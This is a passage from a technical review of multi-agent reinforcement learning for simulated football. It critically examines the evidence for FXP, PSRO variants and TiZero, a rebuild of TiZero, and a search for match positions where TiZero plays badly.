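FXP's exploitability is half that of the next best method, and the gap is several times the spread between runs. The agents' behaviour also fits the theory. Self-play agents stayed at the edge of the map and struck towards their opponents without advancing, because an agent that advanced alone would face three enemies. FXP's agents waited and then attacked together, but against defensive opponents they sometimes waited until the match ended in a draw.

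FXP was still exploitable, since its challenger gained about as much as one kill is worth. Its true exploitability may be higher, because a challenger trained for longer could find more weaknesses. The fixed budget may also have hurt PSRO, which had 5 million frames to train each new team from scratch, while FXP's main policy trained for 50 million in total.

### The football test

For eleven-a-side football, Xu and colleagues ran FXP with MAPPO for 100 rounds, using 1,000 parallel threads. Each agent controls one player and receives 292 numbers, including the goal difference and the time left. The main and counter policies each trained for 20,000 "model steps" per round, which appear to be network updates.

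FXP won over 94% of its matches against both TiKick, the team trained on recorded matches, and the hardest built-in AI, with an average goal difference of at least 2.7. It never trained against the built-in AI, so unlike Song and colleagues' teams, it cannot have learned a trick during training that works only against that bot. At every difficulty level tested, it also had a larger goal difference against the built-in AI than TiKick or a diversity-based version of PSRO did.

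The experiment does not show that the counter policies were responsible for FXP's win over TiKick. It has no eleven-a-side runs of plain self-play, fictitious self-play or ordinary PSRO with the same network, reward and amount of training, though FXP was compared with these methods on the small games and beat them. A long run of fictitious self-play might have beaten TiKick too. Opponent pools can be effective without a separate counter population, as with TiZero, which trained against a pool of its own past versions.

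The opponents were also limited. Xu and colleagues emphasise that TiKick learned from recorded matches and was then fine-tuned by reinforcement learning, while FXP learned from scratch. But Huang and colleagues fine-tuned TiKick only on drills, and it won little more than half of its matches in Lin and colleagues' comparison.

Nobody measured exploitability in football either, because the game is too complex to train a reliable challenger. The 94% figure shows that FXP beats two particular opponents, but it is little evidence of how FXP would fare against a team trained specifically to beat it. In MAgent Battle, FXP's advantage was clearest on that test.

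### Liu and colleagues' diversity rewards

The figures for the diversity-based PSRO come from the paper that introduced it, *Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2021), because the method's code and model were not available. The method rewards each new policy for differing from the existing population in two ways.

Behavioural diversity rewards the policy for reaching situations and taking actions that the current mixture of policies rarely produces. One network learns to predict the outputs of a fixed random network on the population's experience. Where its predictions are poor, the experience is unfamiliar and the policy earns a bonus.

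Response diversity depends on a policy's results against each opponent. Suppose one stored policy beats opponent X by a goal and loses to Y by a goal, while another does the reverse. A new policy that draws with both opponents adds no diversity, because an equal mixture of the stored policies has the same average results. A policy that beats both by a goal earns a bonus, because no mixture can match those results.

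Liu and colleagues also point out that exploitability can misjudge a population. If one player has rock, paper and scissors but the opponent has only rock, the equilibrium of that small game is for the first player always to choose paper, which is fully exploitable even though the player has a perfect set of strategies. Their alternative, population effectivity, measures how well the best mixture of a population would do against the strongest possible opponent. Neither measure was practical in football, so they reported goal differences against the built-in AI.

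In full matches, policies trained with both bonuses had the largest goal differences and won 74% of the time against self-play and 78% against plain PSRO. FXP's football test lacks these comparisons. However, the agent appears to have controlled one player at a time, since its input describes a single "active player" and it trained with a single-agent algorithm. If so, it had no learning teammates, and the result cannot show whether a population helps teammates change together.

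The comparison with FXP is uneven because it reuses earlier figures. Liu and colleagues trained for 300,000 model steps, while FXP's two policies used 4 million in total. If both figures refer to network updates, FXP had about thirteen times as many, with larger batches. The difference in results could come from training time, the number of controlled players or the algorithm.

### Later tests at five-a-side

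McAleer and colleagues, who describe FXP as concurrent work on a similar algorithm, provide the closest substitute for the missing comparison. They tested Team-PSRO, a form of PSRO in which each best response is a jointly trained team, in full five-a-side matches with four learned players. Every method used MAPPO with the same shaped reward and trained for 1.5 billion steps, or about 500,000 matches, with three runs each.

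Team-PSRO had a better final rating and a larger goal difference against the built-in AI than self-play. It also beat fictitious play and a version of fictitious self-play that favours some opponents over others. The ranking was the same whether each player observed only the three nearest opponents or the whole pitch. This is better evidence that training against a population helps than the eleven-a-side test, because the learning algorithm, reward and training budget were equal. But the experiment does not test FXP's distinctive feature, a continuously trained main policy, because Team-PSRO does not have one.

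A second version, Team-PSRO Mix-and-Match, which builds extra teams by combining players from different stored teams, did better still. Five stored teams of four players allow 5⁴ = 625 combinations, and the researchers added two random ones in each round. These teams need evaluation matches but no training.

A later method, S-PSRO, addresses a weakness in how Team-PSRO finds its responses by letting players decide in sequence with information about earlier choices. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), who introduced it in *Leveraging Team Correlation for Approximating Equilibrium in Two-Team Zero-Sum Games*, argue that MAPPO's simultaneous updates let a team search only some of its joint policies, so an opposing team that can search others may exploit the result. Their objection also applies to FXP, which used MAPPO in football too.

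*Computing Ex Ante Equilibrium in Heterogeneous Zero-Sum Team Games* describes a different restriction, which arises when teammates share one policy, using another version of team rock-paper-scissors. If player 1 chooses b, the team plays scissors whatever player 2 does. If both choose a, it plays rock, and otherwise it plays paper. To beat rock, player 1 must choose a and player 2 must choose b. Two players with the same policy who each choose a with probability x earn −(1 − x)² against rock, so their best response is also rock, and PSRO stops there. H-PSRO avoids this by training separate policies in turn. A player identifier, as in the XOR game, would also remove the restriction, and FXP's football input includes one.

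S-PSRO and H-PSRO both did better than Team-PSRO at five-a-side, but neither study tested FXP. *Learning Global Nash Equilibrium in Team Competitive Games with Generalized Fictitious Cross-Play* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) extends FXP and again reports a win rate of over 94% in football.

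## TiZero and learning the full game from scratch

FXP's football test could not show which part of the method made it strong. TiZero, which Lin and colleagues published in the same year, raises the same question on a larger scale. It also learned eleven-a-side football without recorded matches, controlling ten players while a simple script moved the goalkeeper. Lin and colleagues name three obstacles: coordinating many players, planning over a long match with few goals, and non-transitivity. TiZero combined a remedy for each in a single 45-day training run.

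### Making goals less rare

A team that plays at random from a normal kick-off hardly ever scores, so TiZero begins with a curriculum of ten levels. The levels differ in the strength of the opposing players and in where the players and the ball start. Strength ranges from 0 to 1, and higher values make the opponents quicker and give them more stamina.

At level 1, the learning team starts close to the opponent's goal, with the ball nearby, and soon learns to shoot. At level 5, it starts further out and has to plan a longer attack to beat the goalkeeper. At level 10, it has to get past the whole opposing team. The team moves up a level when its win rate passes a threshold, which Lin and colleagues do not give. Baghi, Sjölund and colleagues (2025) had to guess the threshold when they rebuilt the system for *Improving Sample Efficiency in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Simulated Football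 Games*. They also found that the difficulty rises unevenly, with a large jump between levels 7 and 8.

At each level, TiZero plays against a copy of the team that passed the previous level, and the first opponent is an untrained network. It never trains against the built-in AI, so, like FXP, it cannot have learned a trick that works only against that bot. Early copies have probably not learned much about defending, which makes the first goals even easier to score.

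Lin and colleagues also add four small rewards to the simulator's scoring reward. Every player on the team receives the same amount.

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Scoring or conceding a goal | +1 or −1 |
| Having the ball | +0.0001 per step |
| Completing a pass before a goal | +0.05 |
| Teammates gathering too closely | −0.001 |
| A player leaving the playing area | −0.001 |

Unlike the checkpoint reward, these rewards do not run out after the first few good attacks. They are also zero-sum, so whatever one team earns, the other loses. Lin and colleagues chose this because self-play requires it, but it also gives the team a reason to defend. If a tackle gives the learning team the ball for 100 steps that the opponents would otherwise have had it, the team earns 0.01 instead of losing 0.01.

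The passing reward is by far the largest of the four, and its description is ambiguous. If every completed pass counts, the final team would earn about 0.7 per match from passing, since it makes 19.2 passes and 73% of them reach a teammate. That is most of the value of a goal, and a team could earn it by passing back and forth, as Song and colleagues' teams did when they received a passing reward. If only passes that lead directly to a goal count, the team's 1.30 assists per match would earn 0.065. Baghi and colleagues assumed that every completed pass counts.

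TiZero also gives more weight to goals far in the future. With its discount factor of 0.999, a goal 500 steps away keeps 61% of its value, versus 8% with the 0.995 used in Song and colleagues' comparison.

### One network with a memory

All ten players share one network, which receives the player's number. Lin and colleagues describe an input of 268 numbers, although the parts they list add up to 340:

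- the player's own situation, such as position, tiredness and distance to every other player (87)
- the player's number (11)
- the ball and whoever has it (57)
- the teammates (88)
- the opponents (88)
- the match, including the goal difference and the steps remaining (9).

The simulator's standard observation has 115 numbers and leaves out the score and the time. The critic receives 220 numbers about the whole game and estimates one value for the team.

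The policy network includes an LSTM (long short-term memory), a component that carries a summary of earlier steps forward. Lin and colleagues say it helps with planning further ahead and working out how the opponent plays. The second reason is more persuasive in this simulator, because every player sees the whole pitch but can't tell from a single moment whether the other team tends to press.

The learner trains the network, which has a memory, on short pieces of play, each 25 steps (2.5 seconds) long. At the start of each piece, the learner loads the memory that the player had at that moment of the match. If the memory were blank, the network would learn to act as if every piece began with a kick-off.

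Baghi and colleagues replaced the LSTM with a network without memory to save computation, and their teams still passed all ten levels of the curriculum. So memory isn't necessary for learning the basics, though it might still help against stronger opponents.

Action masking sets the probability of pointless actions to zero. For example, a player cannot slide when a teammate has the ball. Lin and colleagues also let all players act at random for a varying number of steps after the first reset. Otherwise, hundreds of parallel matches would begin from the same position and give the learner many near-copies of the same experience.

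### The joint ratio

TiZero's main change to the learning algorithm concerns how far one round of updates can move the team. Lin and colleagues started from MAPPO, the method that Yu and colleagues tested on the Academy drills. PPO methods compare how likely an action is under the new policy with how likely it was under the old one. MAPPO calculates this ratio for each player and limits each ratio separately. TiZero's version, joint-ratio policy optimisation (JRPO), multiplies the players' ratios and limits the product:

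r = ∏ᵢ πᵢ,new(aᵢ | oᵢ) / πᵢ,old(aᵢ | oᵢ)

L = average of min( r·A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A )

Here aᵢ is player i's action, oᵢ is what the player has observed so far, and A is the team's advantage. The clip function replaces any r outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest end of that range.

Suppose the team does well after a certain joint action, and an update makes each of the ten players' actions 2% more likely. Each player's ratio of new to old probability is 1.02, but the joint ratio is 1.02¹⁰, or about 1.22. This exceeds the limit of 1.2 set by the usual ε of 0.2, so making the actions even more likely in the current round would not increase the objective for this example. MAPPO clips each player's ratio separately, so each could rise to 1.2 and the joint ratio could reach 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2.

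The joint limit therefore tightens as the team grows:

| Learning players | Joint ratio if each player's ratio is 1.02 | Equal ratio per player that reaches the limit of 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.02 | 1.200 |
| 4 | 1.08 | 1.047 |
| 10 | 1.22 | 1.018 |
| 27 | 1.71 | 1.007 |

The policy clip of 0.2 is an assumption, since Lin and colleagues list a clip of 0.2 for the critic but none for the policy. Baghi and colleagues used 0.2 for the policy in their rebuild.

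Limiting the joint ratio does not limit how much any one player's policy can change. If one player's action becomes 50% more likely while the other nine players' actions each become 4% less likely, the joint ratio is only 1.04. All ten players learn from the same advantage, so the method does not assign credit to individuals. Because the players still choose separately, they can only settle into one fixed habit, as in the XOR game. Lin and colleagues suggest that optimising the team's policy as a whole may encourage better coordination, but the formula does not guarantee it.

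Before TiZero, Wu, Ye and colleagues (2021) derived the same kind of objective, which clips a product of ratios, in *Coordinated Proximal Policy Optimization*. They pointed out that some players can use up the shared limit. If nine players have each reached a ratio of 1.02, their product is 1.195, and the tenth player's action can become only 0.4% more likely before the update stops. The paper's method, CoPPO, first clips the product of the teammates' ratios to a narrower range, which TiZero does not do. If that range ends at 1.1 and the overall limit is 1.2, every player can still raise its own ratio to 1.09. CoPPO was competitive with MAPPO in StarCraft battles.

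For a theoretical guarantee, Lin and colleagues cite Sun, Devlin and colleagues (2022), *Trust Region Bounds for Decentralized PPO Under Non-stationarity*. PPO's basic theory says that the policy improves if each update is small enough. Sun and colleagues show that this theory applies directly to a joint policy with a joint ratio, but not to separate ratios, because each player's teammates are changing at the same time. They prove a similar guarantee for separate ratios, provided that the limit on each player's update shrinks as the team grows.

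They also compared the two kinds of clipping in StarCraft battles with 10 and 27 learning agents. Joint clipping did better at every ε they tried, and the gap was larger at 0.5 than at 0.1. However, both methods used the same ε, and a joint limit of 1.1 forces much smaller changes than a separate limit of 1.1 for each agent. Sun and colleagues recommend smaller ε values, such as 0.03 to 0.08, for separate clipping in large teams. Joint clipping may therefore have done better because it took smaller steps, which MAPPO could also do with a smaller ε.

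Zhao and Li (2026), in *Aggregate in the Advantage, Not the Ratio*, separate the two effects. At the start of each round, before the policy has changed, every ratio is 1. They prove that joint and separate ratios then push the policy in the same direction when all agents learn from the team's reward, apart from a constant that changes the size of the step. The ratios differ only once the policy has moved away from the one that played the matches, and from then on the joint ratio is noisier:

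variance of the joint ratio = ∏ᵢ (1 + χᵢ²) − 1

χᵢ² measures how far agent i's policy has moved. If it is 0.01 for every agent, the variance is about 0.10 for ten agents and 6.0 for 196. Zhao and Li's proof assumes that each agent has its own parameters, whereas TiZero's players share a network. However, the variance formula requires only that agents choose their actions independently.

In four artificial games with matched step sizes, the joint ratio did as well as separate ratios with up to 160 agents, as long as the updates were cautious. With 320 agents it did 4% to 8% worse. Large, noisy updates did more damage. In a traffic simulation with 196 sets of traffic lights, the joint ratio collapsed even at standard settings, while separate ratios learned normally.

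These results suggest that using the joint ratio would neither help nor hurt TiZero much. It has only ten learning players, learns from 2.15 million samples at a time on each graphics card, and goes through each batch only twice, so its policy changes little in each round.

Lin and colleagues found that JRPO used 121 GB of graphics memory in football, compared with 196 GB for MAPPO, and trained 1.6 times as fast. TiZero trained on two A100 cards, which together hold at most 160 GB, so MAPPO would not have fitted on them if the measurement used the same batch size as TiZero's training run. JRPO probably saves memory and time because it calculates one value and one advantage per step for the whole team, instead of one of each for every player.

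### A growing pool of opponents

After the curriculum, TiZero plays full-difficulty matches against saved versions of itself. Two stages alternate until the team stops improving.

In the Challenge stage, the team plays 80% of its matches against its newest saved version and 20% against an older one chosen at random. OpenAI Five, a program that plays the video game Dota 2, used the same split. The stage ends when the team wins 80% of its matches against the newest version.

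Because strength can be non-transitive, the Generalise stage uses the whole pool. If p(j) is the team's current win rate against opponent j, it meets that opponent with probability

(1 − p(j))² / Σₘ (1 − p(m))²

where the sum runs over all opponents in the pool. Suppose the pool contains three opponents, and the team beats them 90%, 70% and 40% of the time. The weights are 0.01, 0.09 and 0.36, so the team plays the first in about 2% of matches, the second in 20% and the third in 78%. Lin and colleagues took this idea from AlphaStar. When the average win rate over the pool passes 80%, the team saves a copy of itself in the pool and returns to the Challenge stage.

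The average win rate can hide a weakness. A team that always beats nine opponents and always loses to the tenth averages 90% and passes. The sampling rule helps by having such a team play all its matches against the tenth opponent, but the team can still move on without winning any of them.

Each version in the pool also continues from the weights of the one before. Unlike FXP, TiZero does not train separate counter policies from scratch to look for weaknesses. Its sampling rule therefore does not address the problem self-play had in team rock-paper-scissors.

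### How well the final team played

Lin and colleagues trained TiZero for 45 days on 800 CPUs and two A100 graphics cards, though they give the time as about 40 days in their introduction. If each CPU was a single core, 45 days of training took about 864,000 processor-hours, more than six times what Song and colleagues used for their whole comparison of seven methods.

The researchers rated every system with TrueSkill, which estimates strength from match results. The opponents were a fixed pool that contained the rival systems and all the saved versions of TiZero. The published conference paper by Lin and colleagues gives these results:

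| System | Won (%) | Drawn (%) | Lost (%) | Goal difference | Passes completed (%) | TrueSkill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TiZero | 85.0 | 8.5 | 6.5 | 2.27 | 73 | 45.2 |
| TiKick | 54.3 | 22.2 | 23.5 | 0.71 | 65 | 37.2 |
| JiDi_3rd | 43.0 | 23.2 | 33.8 | −0.02 | 44 | 35.0 |
| WeKick | 26.8 | 29.0 | 44.2 | −0.47 | 53 | 30.9 |
| Rule-based 1 | 23.1 | 28.7 | 48.2 | −0.60 | 64 | 28.2 |
| Rule-based 2 | 22.7 | 27.8 | 49.5 | −0.71 | 63 | 27.1 |
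| Built-in AI, hard | 15.6 | 24.8 | 59.6 | −1.06 | 66 | 24.9 |

JiDi_3rd came third in a 2022 competition on JiDi, a Chinese platform where programs play each other. It started from a pretrained model and improved through self-play. The two rule-based programs were written by hand and finished 15th and 35th in the Kaggle contest.

TiZero is clearly the strongest system in the table. With TrueSkill's default settings, its eight-point lead over TiKick corresponds to winning roughly nine decisive matches in ten. The 85.0% win rate is harder to interpret because it is an average over opponents of very different strength, presumably the same pool used for the TrueSkill ratings. Early versions of TiZero raise that average, while late versions lower it because they are nearly as strong as the final team. TiZero also trained to beat its saved versions, which its rivals had never played. Lin and colleagues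 do not report how often TiZero beat TiKick alone.

A result from outside the pool supports the ranking. TiZero ranked first on JiDi's public leaderboard on 28 October 2022, with a win rate of 95.8% against other people's submissions.

TiZero averaged 19.2 passes and 1.30 assists per match, compared with 7.0 and 0.61 for TiKick. Lin and colleagues take this as evidence that TiZero's players cooperate more. The passing figures support that, because TiZero passes more often than any rival and completes a larger share of its passes, though the passing reward may explain some of the extra passes. The assists are weaker evidence, because TiZero had more of them mainly by scoring more goals. About 38% of its goals came from an assist, compared with 34% for TiKick and 38% for the built-in AI.

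In recorded matches, TiZero plays more varied football than Song and colleagues saw from teams trained against the scripted bot. Its defenders hold a line high up the pitch to catch opponents offside, and under pressure they clear the ball while one forward stays upfield. In attack, the team plays long balls to a player who times his run to stay onside, and it crosses from the wing after a throw-in. These are selected examples, so they show that the team can play this way but not how often it does.

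### What the evidence says about each part

TiZero combined at least seven changes in one run, and knowing which ones mattered would help explain why other methods fail in full matches. Lin and colleagues did test two parts separately, but in much smaller games:

| Part of TiZero | Where Lin and colleagues tested it separately | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Joint ratio | Overcooked and particle worlds, six runs each | As good as or better than MAPPO, MAT and QMIX |
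| Challenge and Generalise stages | Tic-Tac-Toe and Connect-Four, three runs each | Better than either stage alone or playing only the newest version |
| Curriculum | Nowhere | |
| Shaping rewards | Nowhere | |
| Player number, memory, action masking | Nowhere | |

In Overcooked, agents prepare soup together in a small kitchen. The particle worlds use the landmark task from Lowe and colleagues' study. JRPO also took less time to train than the other methods in these games.

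The training settings make these results a poor guide to football. The learner went through each batch ten times with a learning rate of 0.0007 in both games, but twice with a learning rate of 0.0001 in football. Zhao and Li's analysis implies that joint and separate ratios differ more the further the policy moves during a round, so the small games would exaggerate any difference. All the methods also shared the same settings, which raises the same doubt as Sun and colleagues' StarCraft tests. JRPO may have done better because its limit was tighter.

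The self-play tests use Tic-Tac-Toe on a three-by-three board and a four-by-four version of Connect-Four. Each side is a single player, so no teammates have to change together. In Tic-Tac-Toe, the researchers also measured how varied the saved opponents were. The index was 8.11 for the two stages together, about 7.2 for either stage alone and 6.65 for training against only the newest version. The combination does seem to produce more varied opponents, which should help against non-transitivity. These tests don't show whether it does so in football, where ten players have to find a new way of playing together.

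The appendices illustrate the curriculum, list the settings and add results from the small games, but they don't test how well the football agents play with a component removed. The only football comparisons between JRPO and MAPPO measure memory use and training speed.

At the end of the curriculum, TiZero was rated just below the hard built-in AI. Its rating then rose through the Challenge and Generalise stages and levelled off at about 45, so it gained most of its strength after the curriculum. This doesn't show that the choice of opponents caused the gain, because the later stages also provided far more training, and a team that skipped the curriculum might never have reached them.

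Neither a curriculum nor a joint ratio seems to be necessary for learning the full game, though a curriculum may still save time. FXP and the IPPO team that Song and colleagues trained both learned eleven-a-side football from scratch without either, although Song and colleagues describe their team as highly exploitable.

The strongest teams (TiZero, FXP and Song and colleagues' league) all trained against many saved opponents and used a great deal of computation. This fits the idea that varied opponents matter more than the exact form of the update, but the three systems also differ in their rewards, inputs and training time, so this is not a controlled comparison.

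A controlled test would repeat the run several times, leaving out one part each time. Five such runs would take 225 days on the same cluster and would still provide only one run of each kind. Lin and colleagues also did not release the training code. The TiZero project page provides the final agent and tools for playing matches against it, so other researchers can test how the finished team plays, but to find out how it learned they have to rebuild the system from its description.

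## Retraining and stress-testing TiZero

Lin and colleagues' results leave open whether a smaller research group could repeat TiZero's training, and whether the finished team is as strong as its win rates suggest. One later study rebuilt the system on single machines, and another searched for match positions in which the finished team plays badly.

### A rebuild that trains for a week

In *Towards Better Sample Efficiency in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Exploration*, Baghi, Sjölund and colleagues (2025) trained their rebuilt TiZero for 170 million steps per run, or about 57,000 matches. Each run took about a week on a machine with 12 processor cores and one graphics card. That is roughly 2,000 processor-hours, compared with an estimated 864,000 for the original. The researchers, most of whom work at the games company Electronic Arts, argue that games developers need to retrain and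 adjust teams far more often than a 40-day run allows. The figures differ in important ways in the published version, *Improving Sample Efficiency in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Simulated Football Games*.

To save time, they lowered the win rate a team needs to move on. The threshold rises from 55% at the first level of the curriculum to 75% at the eighth, and is 75% instead of 80% in the Challenge and Generalise phases. Curriculum matches last at most 500 steps, have no offside rule and end at the first goal or foul.

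Baghi and colleagues suspected that TiZero needs so many matches because it explores too little, so they added a bonus for reaching unfamiliar positions. A learner cannot simply count how often it has visited each position, because 22 players almost never stand in exactly the same places twice. Random network distillation, which Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, introduced for single agents, gets round this with two neural networks:

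bonus(s) = ‖ f̂(s) − f(s) ‖²

As in Liu and colleagues' bonus for behavioural diversity, a predictor network f̂ learns to copy the outputs of a fixed random target network f, and a large error indicates an unfamiliar position. The error for a kick-off soon falls close to zero, while the first attack down the wing still earns a bonus.

The target network always gives the same output for the same position, so the error in predicting it shrinks with enough practice. If the bonus came instead from errors in predicting what happens next, the team would keep earning it for shots, however familiar they became, because the same shot sometimes goes in and sometimes doesn't.

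Burda and colleagues' best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level of *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which rewards are hundreds of steps apart. Reaching a new room usually means progress. In football, ten players can reach an unfamiliar position just by scattering across the pitch, so novelty is a weaker sign of progress. The novelty bonus also fades as the predictor learns to generalise, a drawback that *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) describes.

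Baghi and colleagues calculate the bonus from the 220 numbers that TiZero's critic receives, and give every player the same amount:

reward = TiZero's reward + 0.0001 × bonus(s′)

If the error for the new position s′ is 0.5, each player earns 0.00005, half of what the team earns for having the ball for one step. All ten players earn the same amount, so this reward doesn't help identify which of them found the new position.

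The bonus starts only after 14 million steps, so that the networks can warm up first. At the average pace, a run would have passed two or three of the ten levels by then. The bonus therefore probably did little to help the team score its first goals, although such bonuses are usually added because goals are rare.

### Testing the 13.3% gain

The published version gives these averages over five runs of each kind, leaving out the most extreme runs:

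| | Plain TiZero | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Curriculum levels passed | 10 | 10 |
| Hours per level | 5.63 | 5.36 |
| Challenge phases passed | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Hours per Challenge phase passed | 60.15 | 47.02 |
| Generalise phases passed | none | 0.25 |
| Hours per Generalise phase passed | | 19.78 |

Plain TiZero averaged 5.6 hours per level, so all ten levels of the curriculum took about 56 hours. A run that then spent 60 hours on the Challenge phase had roughly 57 hours left for the Generalise phase, which no plain run completed.

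Baghi and colleagues conclude from these results that the bonus improves sample efficiency by an average of 13.3%. This matches the simple average of two time savings, 4.8% per curriculum level and 21.8% per Challenge phase. The 4.8% saving is too small to mean much, since it is 0.27 hours and the standard deviation between runs with the bonus was 1.06 hours.

The second saving is larger but counts only the phases that runs completed, so a run that never got through the Challenge phase adds nothing to the average, however long it trained. Suppose half of the runs with the bonus passed after 47 hours and the other half were still in that phase when training stopped, after about 120 hours there. The average wait would be at least about 84 hours, longer than the plain version's 60.

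The first version of the study measured progress mainly by the number of phases passed and reported an 18.8% gain from the bonus, but its plain TiZero passed only 7.6 levels on average. In the published version, plain TiZero does much better, while the results with the bonus are unchanged. Counting levels and phases together, plain TiZero now passes 11 and the version with the bonus 10.75, so the bonus no longer shows an advantage on the study's original measure.

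The best evidence for the bonus comes from the Generalise phase, in which the team has to beat a pool of earlier versions. Some runs with the bonus completed it in about 20 hours, while the plain runs failed despite having more time. Broader experience could plausibly help against varied opponents. But very few runs got that far, and the first version of the study lists a time of 15.9 hours for plain TiZero in this phase, so one plain run had probably completed it. The reported average was still zero because the averaging drops extreme runs.

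### How the week-old teams played

Baghi and colleagues had the best team from each run play 50 matches against the built-in AI on its medium setting. The plain version took 0.66 shots per match and scored from 5.5% of them, while the version with the bonus took 0.11 and scored from 22.7%. The study presents the higher scoring rate as more accurate shooting, but over 250 matches it amounts to only about six goals from 28 shots. The plain version would have scored about nine goals from 165 shots, so it scored slightly more often, though both versions almost never scored.

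The rebuilt TiZero scored poorly even though 170 million steps is not a short training run for this simulator. Song and colleagues' IPPO teams beat the hard bot in about half of their eleven-a-side matches after 100 million steps. Those teams trained against the bot they were tested on, while the rebuilt TiZero played a scripted opponent only at the first level of its curriculum. Learning to play football through self-play seems to take far more experience than learning to beat one script, even with a curriculum and shaped rewards.

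A second kind of added reward did worse. A small network learned to assign a reward to each player's action, using TiZero's own reward as a guide. Teams trained this way got through each of the early levels in only 1.8 hours, but on average they stopped at the eighth level, and none completed a Challenge phase. Against the medium bot, they kept the ball much longer than the other teams, made about five passes per match and scored no goals. The researchers suspect that these teams overfitted to simple strategies, such as running into the goal with the ball, that stop working at harder levels.

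Baghi and colleagues acknowledge that they had to assume many details because they did not have Lin and colleagues' training code. They also acknowledge that they left out TiZero's memory layers, did not search extensively for good settings, and do not know whether their results would hold over 40 days. Their study shows that a week of training on one machine gets through the curriculum and roughly one phase of self-play, but it cannot show whether the original system needed all 45 days of its training.

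### Searching for positions that TiZero plays badly

Lin and colleagues measured TiZero's strength in whole matches. In *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (2024), Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues instead looked for individual positions in which the finished team makes mistakes. Their method, MADRID, is also the subject of a chapter in Samvelyan's thesis, *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*. One of TiZero's developers gave them 48 versions of the team saved during training.

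The search needs a way to tell a mistake from a hopeless position. If TiZero concedes with three attackers in front of an empty goal, any team would have conceded. MADRID therefore compares TiZero with another team in the same position:

regret = V(reference, TiZero) − V(TiZero, TiZero)

Here V is 1 if the first-named team scores, −1 if its opponent does, and 0 if nobody scores within 128 steps, or about 13 seconds. The reference team is one of the 48 saved versions or the built-in AI at one of its three settings. If the reference team scores against TiZero from a given position, but neither side scores when TiZero plays itself from there, the regret is 1 because TiZero missed a better choice. The maximum is 2, when the reference team scores and TiZero concedes when playing itself.

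The true regret compares TiZero with the best possible team. Nobody has that team, but it would do at least as well as any reference team, so the estimate is a lower bound on the true regret, apart from the effects of chance.

A position consists of the coordinates of the ball and the 20 outfield players. The search divides the pitch into 160 cells according to where the ball is, and keeps a separate grid for each of the 51 reference teams. It starts with random positions and then repeats these steps:

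1. Pick a stored position and its reference team.
2. Move the players and the ball by small random amounts.
3. Play the new position four times in each pairing and average the regret.
4. Store the new position in the cell for its ball location if the cell is empty or the new regret is higher than the stored one.

The grid keeps the worst position for each part of the pitch, so the search cannot be limited to one weakness. It also needs no training and no access to the inside of TiZero's network. One run of 5,000 rounds took about eight and a half days on one graphics card and ten processors.

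Making small changes to bad positions was a better way to find new ones than drawing positions at random. A version of the search that kept the grid but always drew new positions at random did almost as well at first, then fell behind.

### What the search found

In about 90% of the stored positions, a nominally weaker reference team did better than TiZero. Overall, the reference team scored against TiZero about 70% of the time, usually within a few seconds. The search found such positions all over the pitch, and the worst tended to have the ball close to TiZero's goal. The highest regret in the published example was 1.75. Stronger reference teams, from later in TiZero's training, exposed larger errors than early ones.

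The search looks for positions where TiZero does badly and discards the rest, so a successful search should produce a high share of failures. These percentages therefore do not describe ordinary play. On random positions, TiZero's average regret was slightly below zero, meaning it did slightly better on average than the reference teams.

Chance also inflates the regret figures somewhat. Suppose the reference team scores half the time from a position and TiZero never scores against itself there. The true regret is 0.5, but in one test out of 16 the reference will score in all four attempts and the search will record a regret of 1. Since the grid keeps the highest value recorded, lucky results tend to stay in it.

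Samvelyan and colleagues watched the positions with the highest regret and describe eleven kinds of error:

| What TiZero did | What the reference team did |
|---|---|
| Passed to a teammate who was clearly offside | Ran at goal and scored |
| Shot into its own goal | Counter-attacked, often scoring |
| Failed to stop an opponent moving slowly with the ball | Walked past three defenders and scored |
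| Shot from a narrow angle | Moved to a better position first |
| Ran at goal and shot | Passed to a better-placed teammate, who scored |
| Shot while sprinting | Stopped sprinting, then shot |
| Ran back and forth with the ball | Attacked the goal |
| Left an attacker room to shoot | Closed the attacker down |
| Ran back as a team, leaving one attacker alone near the opponent's goal | Found a better position and scored |
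| Hesitated before shooting | Shot at once |
| Ignored a loose ball near the opponent's goal | Reached it before the goalkeeper |

The study reports that hesitating before a shot was the most common error when the reference was a scripted bot, but not how often each error occurs among the stored positions or in normal matches. All three bots also passed to well-placed teammates in positions where TiZero ran on and shot. TiZero's high pass count in Lin and colleagues' results therefore does not mean it passes at the right moments.

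The search can place players almost anywhere, so some of the positions may never come up in a match. TiZero also has to start from them with no earlier play in its memory. An own goal from an odd arrangement of players may be a response to a situation that never occurred in training.

The slow-running attacker is a more serious weakness because an opponent can use it in any match. TiZero's players always sprint, and they usually defend by blocking an opponent's path instead of tackling. A team trained mainly against copies of itself would seldom meet an attacker who walks, so it would get little practice stopping one. The curriculum and the pool of past versions do not fix this, because every opponent in them comes from the same line of training.

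### What this means for win rates

A win rate averages over the positions that arise against a particular set of opponents, so a serious weakness can have almost no effect on it if those opponents rarely exploit it. Suppose a position arises once in 50 matches and leads to a goal against TiZero 70% of the time. TiZero would concede an average of 0.014 goals per match from it, which is negligible beside its average goal difference of 2.27. An opponent that learned to create the same position five times per match would score an average of 3.5 goals per match from it. TiZero's win rates of 85.0% against a fixed pool and 95.8% on a public leaderboard don't rule out such a weakness.

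Samvelyan and colleagues cite a precedent from Go, where researchers trained an opponent that beat KataGo, a leading Go program, in more than 97% of games. Amateurs could easily beat this opponent, but it beat KataGo by tricking it into blunders. This weakness had not shown up in KataGo's ordinary results against strong players.

The search found positions where TiZero errs, but it did not test whether an opponent could steer a match into them. To test that, someone would have to train a challenger against the finished team over full matches, as Littman did in grid soccer. The public TiZero package could then run the test matches.

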